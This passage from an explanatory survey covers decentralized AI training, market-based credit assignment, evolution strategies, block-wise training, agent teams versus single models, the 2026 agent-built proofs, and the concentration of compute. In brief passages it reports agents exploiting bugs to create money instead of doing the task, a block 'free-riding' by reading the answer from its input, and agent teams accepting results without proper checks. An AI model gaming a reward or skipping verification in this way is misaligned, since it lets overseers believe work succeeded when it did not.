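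*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect used this approach to improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Anyone could contribute computers, and Epoch AI reports that more than 800 took part. The system discarded problems on which all attempts scored the same, since the model could learn nothing from them. It therefore had to generate more attempts, and the contributors' computers did four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model.

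Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than the model it started from, although it isn't clear whether distributed training or a more general problem with this kind of learning caused this. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

### One model under shared or central control

All of these methods distribute the hardware but still train a single model. DiLoCo's workers don't specialize for long, because the shared model overwrites their copies after every round. Each Pluralis participant holds a few layers that can do almost nothing alone, but backpropagation coordinates every change to them, so the finished model's abilities aren't emergent in the sense used here.

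The projects differ more in how centralized their control is. Kryś and colleagues distinguish between sending all updates through one server and having one organization decide what each computer does. Decoupled DiLoCo is centralized in both ways, since it has a single syncer and Google owns the machines. INTELLECT-1's computers exchanged updates directly with each other, but Prime Intellect ran the project and approved the contributors.

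Covenant-72B came closer to distributed control because anyone with suitable hardware could join. But the validator decided whose updates to use, and participants exchanged those updates through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare. Covenant AI chose the model's design and training text. It changed the training settings twice during the run, once because fewer people had joined than it expected and once because the model had almost stopped improving.

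## How does each part learn what to change?

The methods for training over slow connections all use backpropagation to work out how each parameter should change. A population of separate agents needs some other way to tell whether each agent helped, a problem researchers call credit assignment. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) gives the example of a chess program that has just lost. The mistake usually comes before the program's last move, and may come much earlier in the game.

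Backpropagation computes a separate correction for every parameter, while a population with a shared reward, such as the result of a game, gets only one number for all its parts.

### Holland's bucket brigade

John Holland of the University of Michigan, who invented genetic algorithms, tried to solve the problem by having the parts pay one another. His "classifier systems", which date from the 1970s, consist of many rules of the form "if the situation looks like this, do that". Rules that match the current situation bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it, since that rule set up the situation. Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems* reports that Holland compared each rule to a middleman in a chain of trade. He called the method the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire.

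Suppose a robot is locked in a room, with a battery outside. Rule A unlocks the door, rule B opens it, and rule C picks up the battery, which earns a reward of 50. Each rule starts with 100 units of money and always bids a tenth of what it has:

*new wealth = old wealth − own bid + payment from the next rule (or the reward)*

In the first run, all three rules bid 10. A and B each pay 10 and receive 10, while C pays 10 and receives 50. C is now richer and bids 14 in the second run, so B makes a profit of 4. A makes its first small profit in the third run.

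| Successful runs | Wealth of A (unlock) | Wealth of B (open) | Wealth of C (pick up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100 | 111 | 208 |
| 10 | 128 | 206 | 361 |
| 20 | 229 | 343 | 451 |
| 50 | 455 | 486 | 498 |

Grefenstette proved that if the reward stays the same, all the rules in a chain end up equally rich. In this example, each rule's wealth approaches 500 and its bid approaches 50, the full value of the battery. The method needs no record of the whole sequence, because each rule deals only with the ones just before and after it.

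A simpler scheme, which Grefenstette called profit sharing, waits until the reward arrives and then credits every rule that acted during the run. Rule A would gain credit as quickly as rule C, but so would a rule that had made the robot turn in circles on the way to the door.

Classifier systems learned some useful tasks. In 1983 David Goldberg trained one with 60 rules to control a simulated gas pipeline and detect leaks, which took about 1,000 simulated days. But long chains of rules learned slowly. The effect of the reward moves back by only one rule per run, so A needs 27 successful runs to get halfway from 100 to 500. The first rule in a chain of 100 would need about 1,000 runs, even if nothing went wrong.

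*Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* (Cliff and Ross, 1995) quotes a 1989 review by Stewart Wilson and Goldberg that called these chains of rules "quite fragile". A run that starts with an early rule has more chances to fail before it reaches the reward. Later rules also receive reward more often, because many different sequences lead to them.

Cliff and Ross saw chains break when they used a simplified classifier system to steer a simulated creature along a corridor to food. Every position in the corridor looked different and had only one right move. The system did well with 6 positions. With 12 or more, it sometimes found nearly perfect rules and then lost them, and at its worst it was slower than wandering at random. The creature passed the position next to the food on every successful trip, so rules for that position received the most reward and produced the most offspring. These offspring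 replaced the few rules that covered the far end of the corridor.

### Baum's Hayek machine

Eric Baum thought Holland's market failed because it lacked property rights. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), he proposed a stricter market called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Baum and Durdanovic argue in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000) that Holland's market can reward harmful rules. The rules that are active when a reward arrives share it, so a rule can profit just by being active at that moment, even if its action does harm.

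In Hayek, one agent at a time owns the whole world, and only the owner can act on it. Each agent is a small program with its own money. In every auction, each agent bids its estimate of the value of the state its actions would lead to, if it can afford it. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, and keeps any reward plus the next winner's payment. Whatever one agent pays, another receives, so an agent that damages the world can profit only if another agent overpays for the result, and agents that keep overpaying go broke. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits.

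One example comes from Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a small grid to let one of them out. In one solution, the winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, rising as the exit came closer. The final reward was 13, so the last agent bid slightly more than it received.

Hayek's best results came from stacking blocks. It had to copy a target stack of colored blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks, and it earned a reward only when the copy was complete and an agent declared it finished. In its best run, after about a week of training on an ordinary computer, Hayek solved almost 90% of problems with targets of 200 blocks. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence. A few removed wrong blocks, about 1,000 specialized in adding right ones, and others declared the stack finished. A neural network that learned to rate positions never handled more than 8 blocks. Planning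 programs could already handle 100 blocks in an easier version of the task, but their programmers had given them the goal, which Hayek had to discover.

The property rules made a big difference. When Baum and Durdanovic chose auction winners at random, with better odds for higher bids, Hayek never solved problems with more than 6 blocks. When bugs let agents create money, the agents exploited the bugs and stopped cooperating on the task.

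Hayek's success didn't carry over to other tasks, and it depended partly on a built-in function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, Hayek managed about 50. On Rubik's cube, Hayek improved for a few days and then stopped with the cube about half solved. Every further advance required a longer piece of code that preserved the progress already made, and random mutation was very unlikely to produce one. Baum and Durdanovic also had to write separate basic instructions for each kind of puzzle.

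Even the block-stacking result was hard to repeat. In 2001 Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt the latest version of Hayek with a few changes (*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*). The system built stacks of 30 blocks when they supplied five rules that together solve any block problem, but it got stuck at about 5 when it had to find the rules itself.

Hayek's prices showed which program had helped, but not which of its instructions to change or how. A gradient shows how to change each parameter.

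*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), a recent revival of Hayek, gets around this problem by using a language model to rewrite the agents. The agents all use the same frozen language model but differ in their written instructions, bids and wealth. They compete in auctions and, as in Hayek, the winner of each auction pays the previous winner. The language model then writes variations on the instructions of rich agents and tries to correct those of bankrupt ones. This is a much better way to search than random mutation.

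Qi and colleagues tested this economy on mathematics problems, with agents that could each write only about 128 tokens at a time. Accuracy rose from 15.9% to an average of 43.9%, and the best run reached 57.0%. A single agent with the same model and no such limits scored 51.9%, which the economy beat only in its best run. The economy made good use of weak agents, but their ability to understand problems and write better instructions came from a model trained by backpropagation.

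### Why random changes get slower with size

A population that learns only from a shared score has to find out by trial and error which changes help, and this gets harder as the number of parts grows.

Suppose a program can't compute the gradient. It moves every parameter slightly up or down at random, measures how the error changes, and credits the whole change to each parameter:

*estimate = (change in error ÷ size of the move) × (+1 if the parameter went up, −1 if it went down)*

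The toy network with two parameters had a gradient of −8 for w and −4 for b. Four moves are equally likely:

| w | b | Change in error ÷ size of the move | Estimate for w | Estimate for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| up | down | −4 | −4 | +4 |
| down | up | +4 | −4 | +4 |
| down | down | +12 | −12 | −12 |

The estimates average −8 and −4, so the method is right on average. But a single estimate for b has the wrong sign half the time, because the larger effect of w on the error hides the effect of b.

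With n parameters, each estimate is the parameter's true gradient entry plus or minus the entries of all the others. If every entry has the same size g, the others add noise of typical size g × √(n − 1). With 101 parameters, the noise is ten times as large as the signal, and an estimate has the right sign 54% of the time. With 10 billion parameters, that falls to 50.0004%.

Moving all the parameters by their estimates still reduces the error on average, but only if the steps are small:

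*expected improvement = s × G − ½ × c × s² × n × G*

Here s is the size of the step, G is the sum of the squared gradient entries, and c measures how sharply the error curves, which this formula assumes is the same in all directions. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, and it includes n because random estimates are much larger than the gradient. In the table, the squares of the two estimates add up to 160 on average, compared with 80 for the true gradient. The best step size is 1 ÷ (c × n), which reduces the error by G ÷ (2 × c × n). With the exact gradient, the same formulas apply without the n, so learning from random changes takes about n times as many steps.

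Justin Werfel, Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung proved a similar result in 2005 for a network with a single layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs, learning by randomly changing the 10,000 parameters is 10,000 times slower than following the exact gradient. Randomly changing the 10 outputs instead is only 10 times slower, because each parameter's share of the credit can then be worked out from its own input. They warned that the exact slowdown depends on the task.

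This is encouraging for societies of agents, because the slowdown can depend on the number of agents instead of the number of parameters inside them, provided each agent has a good way to improve itself once it knows how well it did. Even so, in a society of 1,000 agents, each agent's contribution is hard to detect among the effects of the other 999.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA tried to give each agent a clearer signal. Their *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* (1999) considers large groups of learning agents with little or no central control and a single "world utility" that scores the whole group. One of their solutions was to reward each agent with the difference between the group's score and the score it would have had without that agent. If a group scores 100 and would have scored 97 without one member, that member gets 3. An agent that makes no difference to the score gets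 0, and one that lowers it gets a negative reward.

In some problems, such as routing messages through a network, an agent can use local information to estimate the difference it makes to the result. In general, though, someone has to work out what would have happened without each agent, which takes 1,000 extra evaluations for 1,000 agents. Backpropagation avoids these evaluations by using the exact formula for how every part of a neural network affects the result, but a society of robots or people has no such formula.

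### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, the 1960s technique that includes harmony search as a special case, have become the main way to train neural networks by random changes. In each round, a program makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, and scores them. It then moves the original network toward the noise that scored well:

*new parameters = old parameters + a × the average of (score × noise)*

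The number a sets the size of the step.

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI spread this work over many machines. Each machine could regenerate the random noise the others had used, so they only had to exchange scores. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on 18 cores. On Atari games, an hour of training gave better results than a day of training with a standard reinforcement learning method in 23 games and worse results in 28.

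Like evolution strategies, reinforcement learning in games has to work from scores, so both methods had noisy information. When an exact gradient was available, evolution strategies did much worse than backpropagation. OpenAI reported that they could be 1,000 times slower at learning to recognize handwritten digits.

Researchers therefore assumed that the method would be hopeless for large language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that it could improve models with billions of parameters, using only 30 noisy copies per round. The main test was a number puzzle called Countdown. For example, the numbers 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950, as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved.

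| Model | Before | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies outperformed the reinforcement learning methods with every model in the study, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned those methods separately for each model and used the same settings for all the evolution runs.

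If every parameter had to be learned separately, 30 random changes would reveal almost nothing about 7 billion of them. The slowdown of n assumes that the error curves equally in all directions. If only a few hundred directions matter much, the slowdown is closer to a few hundred. Pretraining probably makes this true, because a model that can already do arithmetic and read English needs only a small adjustment to get better at a number puzzle. Earlier work supports this explanation. Qiu and colleagues note that previous researchers used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters. Those networks mostly had to learn their tasks from scratch.

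Evolution strategies may also suit goals that ordinary training handles awkwardly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to make a model's answers match its statements about its own knowledge. That match depends on two separate answers, while standard training corrects a model one answer at a time.

Both projects started with language models already trained with backpropagation. In late 2025, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues used a more efficient form of evolution strategies to train a tiny language model from scratch. So far, evolution strategies compete with reinforcement learning as a way to improve trained models, but they have not come close to replacing backpropagation in the much larger job of learning language.

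### Local learning rules

Another approach is to give each layer of a network its own learning signal. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses backpropagation, because the error would have to travel backward through connections that exactly match the forward ones. They have proposed more local rules. In feedback alignment, the error travels back through fixed random connections. In target propagation, each layer gets a target for its own output and learns to get closer to it.

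With only a rough learning signal, these rules do nearly as well as backpropagation on handwritten digits, but they did much worse on a harder task. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several of them on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of pictures. To keep the networks closer to the brain, the researchers didn't let them apply the same filter across the whole picture. A network trained with backpropagation got 29% of the test pictures right on its first guess. One trained with feedback alignment got 7%, and those trained with versions of target propagation got less than 2%.

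Newer methods divide a network into blocks of several layers and use backpropagation only inside each block. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) builds on one such method from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Each block learns to recover the correct next character of a text after random noise has corrupted it, using the preceding text as a guide. One block learns to do this with heavy noise, and others with lighter noise. When the finished model runs, the first block starts with pure noise, and each later block refines the result. No error signal has to pass between blocks, so different computers can train them.

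Toth and Oprisa trained a 12-layer network on Wikipedia text in three blocks of four layers. It reached a loss of 1.36 per character, compared with about 1.32 for a similar network trained as a whole. This gap is much smaller than the one between the local rules and backpropagation on ImageNet. But in shorter runs with the same total depth, the loss rose from 2.20 with three blocks to 2.73 with twelve blocks of one layer each.

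The experiments also produced a new kind of free rider, a block that could read the answer from its input when the noise was too light. It got an excellent score in training, but the assembled network's loss reached as high as 14.3, far worse than the 5.5 from random guessing. The designers fixed this with heavier noise, but only after testing the whole network.

Block-wise training has the best chance of changing how large models learn from scratch, since it has nearly matched full backpropagation on real text. It would need to repeat that result on models thousands of times larger. Success would make it easier to spread training over many computers that can each hold only part of a model. It would not show that intelligence can arise from simple parts, since each block is a sizable neural network trained by backpropagation, and the designer decides what every block should learn.

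## Do many interacting agents outperform one large model?

Populations of simple agents have no good way to learn language from scratch, but a developer can train one large model and then run thousands of copies of it. Whether a team of agents can do more than its best member is a separate question from how the members learned, and people argued about it long before anyone could test it.

### One system or many?

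In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI could far outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI that improved its own design would be better at making the next improvement, and a small project with a few key insights might start the process. Hanson replied that progress had nearly always come from many small improvements made in different places and spread through trade and copying. He expected AI projects to exchange tools and knowledge too, so no single system would get far ahead.

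Yudkowsky objected that AIs with different designs couldn't easily exchange what they had learned, and this has mostly been true of neural networks. Developers can't simply transfer a skill from one model to another with a different design. Hanson's predictions about resources were more accurate. Frontier models took far more text and computing power than a small project could obtain, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability.

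In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, who had proposed a market of programs with Mark Miller in 1988, argued that AI could surpass people at every task without any single agent doing so. Companies would develop a growing collection of services, each with a limited job, and some of these services would help develop new ones. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested that general intelligence might first appear across a network of agents, none of them general by itself. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could find company filings, another extract the numbers and a third write code to analyze them. They argued that such networks could develop because a frontier model costs too much for most jobs, which creates demand for cheaper specialists.

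James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas went further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), arguing that intelligence has always been social. They expect the next great increase to come from people and agents working together in new kinds of institutions. They also noted that models trained to reason at length often have a sort of debate with themselves, raising objections and then settling them. In a related experiment, researchers strengthened a feature inside one such model that was linked to surprise in conversation, and its accuracy on the number puzzle Countdown roughly doubled. This is good evidence that argument helps, but weaker evidence for using separate agents, because the argument took place inside a single network.

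Supporters of a single model reply that a stronger model often removes the need for a team. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory, while agents in a team have to summarize what they know in messages, and each summary loses information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* cites Gao and colleagues, who found that the benefits of teams shrink as models improve, and Smit and colleagues, who found that a debate between agents doesn't reliably beat asking one model several times and taking the most common answer.

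### Teams and single agents on a fixed budget

Many comparisons gave the team better instructions, more tools or more computing power than the single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to hold all of these fixed. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, with each model working alone and in four types of team:

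- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralized: a coordinator divides the task among the agents and reviews their work.
- Decentralized: all the agents discuss the task with one another over several rounds.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly.

This made 260 combinations, because one model was no longer available for two of the tasks. Teams had up to four agents. The whole team had the same maximum number of reasoning rounds as the single agent, so each member had fewer.

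The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | about 21 | about 32 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

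Decentralized teams did best at web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). Across all tasks and types of team, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average, but the effect ranged from a 70% loss to an 81% gain.

Financial analysis divides easily into separate tasks. One agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. The coordinator combines their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and often ran out of rounds before it searched broadly enough.

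Minecraft crafting tasks are hard to divide among agents because each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six pieces of diorite on the grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three agents had nothing useful to do, but their messages still used part of the budget. Even the best type of team, the hybrid, completed 39% fewer of these tasks than a single agent.

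Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, since there is less left to gain and coordination takes just as much work. But decentralized teams still did slightly better on the office tasks, 63% of which single agents completed. The full statistical model, which also included the number of tools and the amount of communication, explained 37% of the variation in results. It was more useful for choosing among the five arrangements, correctly predicting the best one in 87% of the cases held back for testing.

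Kim and colleagues estimated that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralized teams and 4.4 in centralized ones, where the coordinator could catch some of them. These factors measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, as it appeared in the agents' records, rather than how often teams failed. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. The estimated growth of errors did not significantly predict success after adjustment for efficiency and other measures. Independent teams were also at a disadvantage because nothing compared their answers, and a simple vote might have removed many of their mistakes.

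The budgets were not perfectly equal either. Kim and colleagues limited the number of rounds, but calculated that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents for the same performance. Some of the gain in financial analysis may have come from this extra computation. The losses in Minecraft are more convincing because the teams lost despite any extra tokens. For software and command-line work, each model attempted only 20 tasks in each arrangement, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

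### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues examined records of agent teams that had failed. In the first version, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarizes, human experts read the work of five systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, such as ignoring an assigned role, repeating finished work, forgetting earlier discussion and accepting a result without a proper check. Clearer roles and better coordination helped but didn't solve the problem. The study later grew to 1,642 records from seven systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

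*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples of how a group of agents estimating the probabilities of events can do worse than its members. On one question, a minority had the right answer but abandoned it after the others criticized it. On another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

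Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not remove all of these failures. They compared agent teams to human organizations, which can fail badly even when their members are capable, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). Two attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem suggest they were partly too pessimistic. In the first, in September 2026, Claude agents needed a special platform, but two months later agents running a newer model succeeded without it. The second team could also build on results from the first proof, so the better model may not fully explain the difference.

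Larger teams also have more to coordinate. If every agent may need to talk to every other, a team of n has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 possible conversations, which is 28 for 8 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. Frederick Brooks made this argument about human programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), warning that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested the idea on agents that build web applications. Tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about 8 agents and then rose, while the team's total kept increasing. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, but the result suggests that small teams are more efficient for this kind of work.

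### More agents or more tokens?

In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent plans a web search, sends other agents to look into different parts of the question at the same time, and combines what they find. Anthropic described the system in June 2025, and ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* summarizes its account. On Anthropic's own research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%.

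The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The company put a single agent's use at about 4 times a chat, so the team probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the agent it beat. Differences in token use explained 80% of the variation in performance among many runs. This suggests that a large part of the team's advantage came from using more tokens, though it doesn't establish what share of this particular gain did. The company didn't report how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

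Using four times as much compute on one agent may be hard, though, because a model can take in only so much text at once, and a long search eventually fills that space. If ten agents each read a different hundred pages and return one page of notes, the lead agent gets the main points of a thousand pages by reading only ten. Teams have this advantage even when their members are identical, but it shrinks as models learn to handle longer texts. In the same account, Anthropic reported that replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

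### The proofs of 2026

Agent teams have done their most impressive work in mathematics. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The new proof had to depart noticeably from the published one in 34 places.

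People did much of the organizing. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and reproduce the plan they gave the agents at the start, which has 108 milestones and draws on 139 papers and books. People also helped with the hardest repair, after the agents discovered that a key claim in a 1986 proof was false. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to close the gap with a new theorem.

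The thousand Claude agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in November had less direction, although Martin and his co-authors report that the lead agent received 19 automatic reminders of the time left. Anthropic's first proof had taken dozens of agents 11 days and about 6 billion tokens. The thousand agents used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long. They were also about nine times as fast, but they had a newer model and a head start, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a larger team.

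The main benefit of using a thousand agents was probably that it saved time. At 100 tokens per second, a single agent would need nearly eight months to write 2 billion tokens. Nobody has reported running one agent that long to see whether it could finish.

Proofs are unusually easy to divide, even though every step depends on earlier ones. In Lean, an agent can assume step 299 and prove step 300 while another agent is still working on step 299, provided both know exactly what step 299 will state. Agents in Minecraft can't work ahead this way, because they can't craft a wall from diorite that nobody has collected yet. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a project at Tsinghua University that had proved four theorems on the way to the same classification by August. One chain of dependent results in the project was 458 steps long. The Tsinghua system made any change that could affect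 the whole proof one at a time, but running the other tasks in parallel made it 4.2 times as fast.

Lean also gives teams something that most of Cemri's failed teams lacked, a check that can't be talked out of its verdict. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of proving a difficult step each time it tries. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%*

and the proof checker will find the one that worked. In a field without such a check, the team would have one good answer among 99 bad ones and no reliable way to choose. Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places, so real attempts help less than this formula implies. And 100 attempts by one agent would be just as good as one attempt each by 100 agents, only slower.

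OpenAI used an even larger team of agents on a problem that had been open for about 90 years. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations for the motion of fluids can break down in a finite time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) puts the team at 10,000 agents. They found the solution 88 hours after the first agent started, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. According to ClawBeat's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), which summarizes an essay by the business professor Ethan Mollick, people set the goal and redirected the work once, while the agents organized the rest themselves and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

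OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort is the best candidate so far for an emergent ability in a team of agents, but there is no comparison with a single agent. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it began the effort partly because its internal model had suddenly become much better. He also recounts that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on related problems with AI assistants for almost a year and made a breakthrough in August, before OpenAI's agents started, so a large swarm was evidently not the only way to make progress.

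### What would count as emergence?

Teams of agents produce behavior that nobody planned. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes agents that had to choose between two meaningless options and converged on one, although nothing rewarded them for agreeing. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents that were given three hours in Minecraft and told to build a thriving civilization. An agent called Ada became the leader, apparently because its name came first in the directory. The agents wrote rules, issued permits and kept a ledger of rations. They also cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds and spent the rest of the run in crowded shelters, short of food.

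The government that the 50 agents formed is sophisticated, but it is an emergent behavior rather than an emergent ability, because the agents achieved little with it that one competent player could not have done. They also didn't develop it from simple rules, as ants produce trails, since they had learned about governments in training.

The mathematical teams also got their skills, including how to divide up work, from centrally trained models. Working together added speed, memory outside any single agent, and a way to combine many pieces of work. These benefits of division of labor support Drexler's picture of many services and Hanson's view that large achievements take many contributions, but not the older hope that intelligence would arise from parts that have little of it.

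A fair test of that hope would compare a team of weak models with one strong model, using the same total compute for training and running. The ten 22-billion-parameter models in the earlier scaling example would be suitable, because training all ten takes as much compute as training the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Each uses a little under a third as much compute per token, so with equal compute for running, the ten could write about three times as many tokens in total as Chinchilla. The test would have to bar anyone stronger from coordinating them or writing their instructions. If they solved problems together that Chinchilla couldn't solve, the team would have an ability that neither its members nor a larger model with the same compute had.

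A team of interacting agents would also have to beat the same agents working separately, because repeated attempts alone can solve many more problems. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a cheap model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, up to 250 attempts at each of a set of software problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Even five attempts by the cheap model solved more problems than one attempt by stronger models such as GPT-4o, and cost less. So weak models can beat strong ones at equal running cost when a test can pick out the right answer. But the attempts never interacted, so the improvement was not an emergent ability.

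There is less evidence that interaction among different models helps. Also in 2024, Junlin Wang and colleagues had several freely available models read and improve on one another's answers. The group scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a system's answers to those of a reference model, while GPT-4o scored 57.5%. However, the group required many more model calls than GPT-4o, so the comparison didn't use equal amounts of computation. The following year, Wenzhe Li and colleagues replaced the mixed group with repeated answers from its best model, combined in the same way, and the score rose by 6.6 percentage points.

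## Money, electricity and ownership: who can gather the computers

A fair comparison between a team of models and a single model gives both the same computing power, but in practice a few companies have most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A project with too few chips can't make up the shortfall with better ways of training over slow connections.

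### Why money went to a few owners

Training a model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is true of digital goods in general, and that sellers have to limit copying to earn back the cost of the first copy. Most frontier developers do this by keeping their models' parameters private and charging for access.

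Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion to train equally good models. Each customer pays $200 a year and costs $100 to serve. If one company has 5 million customers, it loses $500 million in the first year, while the other, with 100 million customers, has $9 billion left over, enough to train a model that costs nine times as much. Since more computation reliably gives better models, the company with more customers soon has the better model too.

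Companies that already have a large audience have an advantage. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, pointed to the benefit of using its Gemini models in Google Search, YouTube and other products (S&P Global, 2026). Alphabet pays for the training once and spreads the cost over all these products.

Low copying costs don't always favor companies. Volunteers write Wikipedia for free, though it also took a huge amount of work to create and costs almost nothing to copy. But they mostly give their time, while a large model needs chips and electricity that somebody has to buy. SETI@home's volunteers did pay for their own electricity, and got a place on a leaderboard in return. A project that gives its model away has no sales to fund the next one, so it has to find donors or volunteers again.

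Large owners can also keep their chips busier. Suppose 100 businesses each need one AI server 10% of the time, at random moments. They need 100 servers if each buys its own, but if they share, 20 are enough more than 99.9% of the time. Real demand is less random, because many people work the same hours, but the saving is still large. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calls the ideal a "fungible fleet", in which any site can take on any job (W.Media's *Microsoft launches “planet-scale AI superfactory” in Atlanta*). Separate owners could share machines too, as the grid's designers hoped, but they would have to agree on prices, access and security, while a single owner can move work between machines without such agreements.

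Epoch AI found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew more than ninefold in 2023 and 2024, while the cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months. But older businesses have paid for much of the equipment. Microsoft, which was selling software long before it sold AI, made nearly $134 billion in profit in its latest fiscal year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Volunteer projects had no such business to fund them.

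### Spending in 2026

Quiroz-Gutierrez lists what five companies expected to spend in 2026 on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets:

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, which includes xAI | Up to $88 billion |
| Total | Up to $828 billion |

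Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. Fitzgerald calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that the first four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Kryś and colleagues counted $145 million in funding for the most prominent startups in decentralized training, which the four companies would spend in about an hour and a half at that rate.

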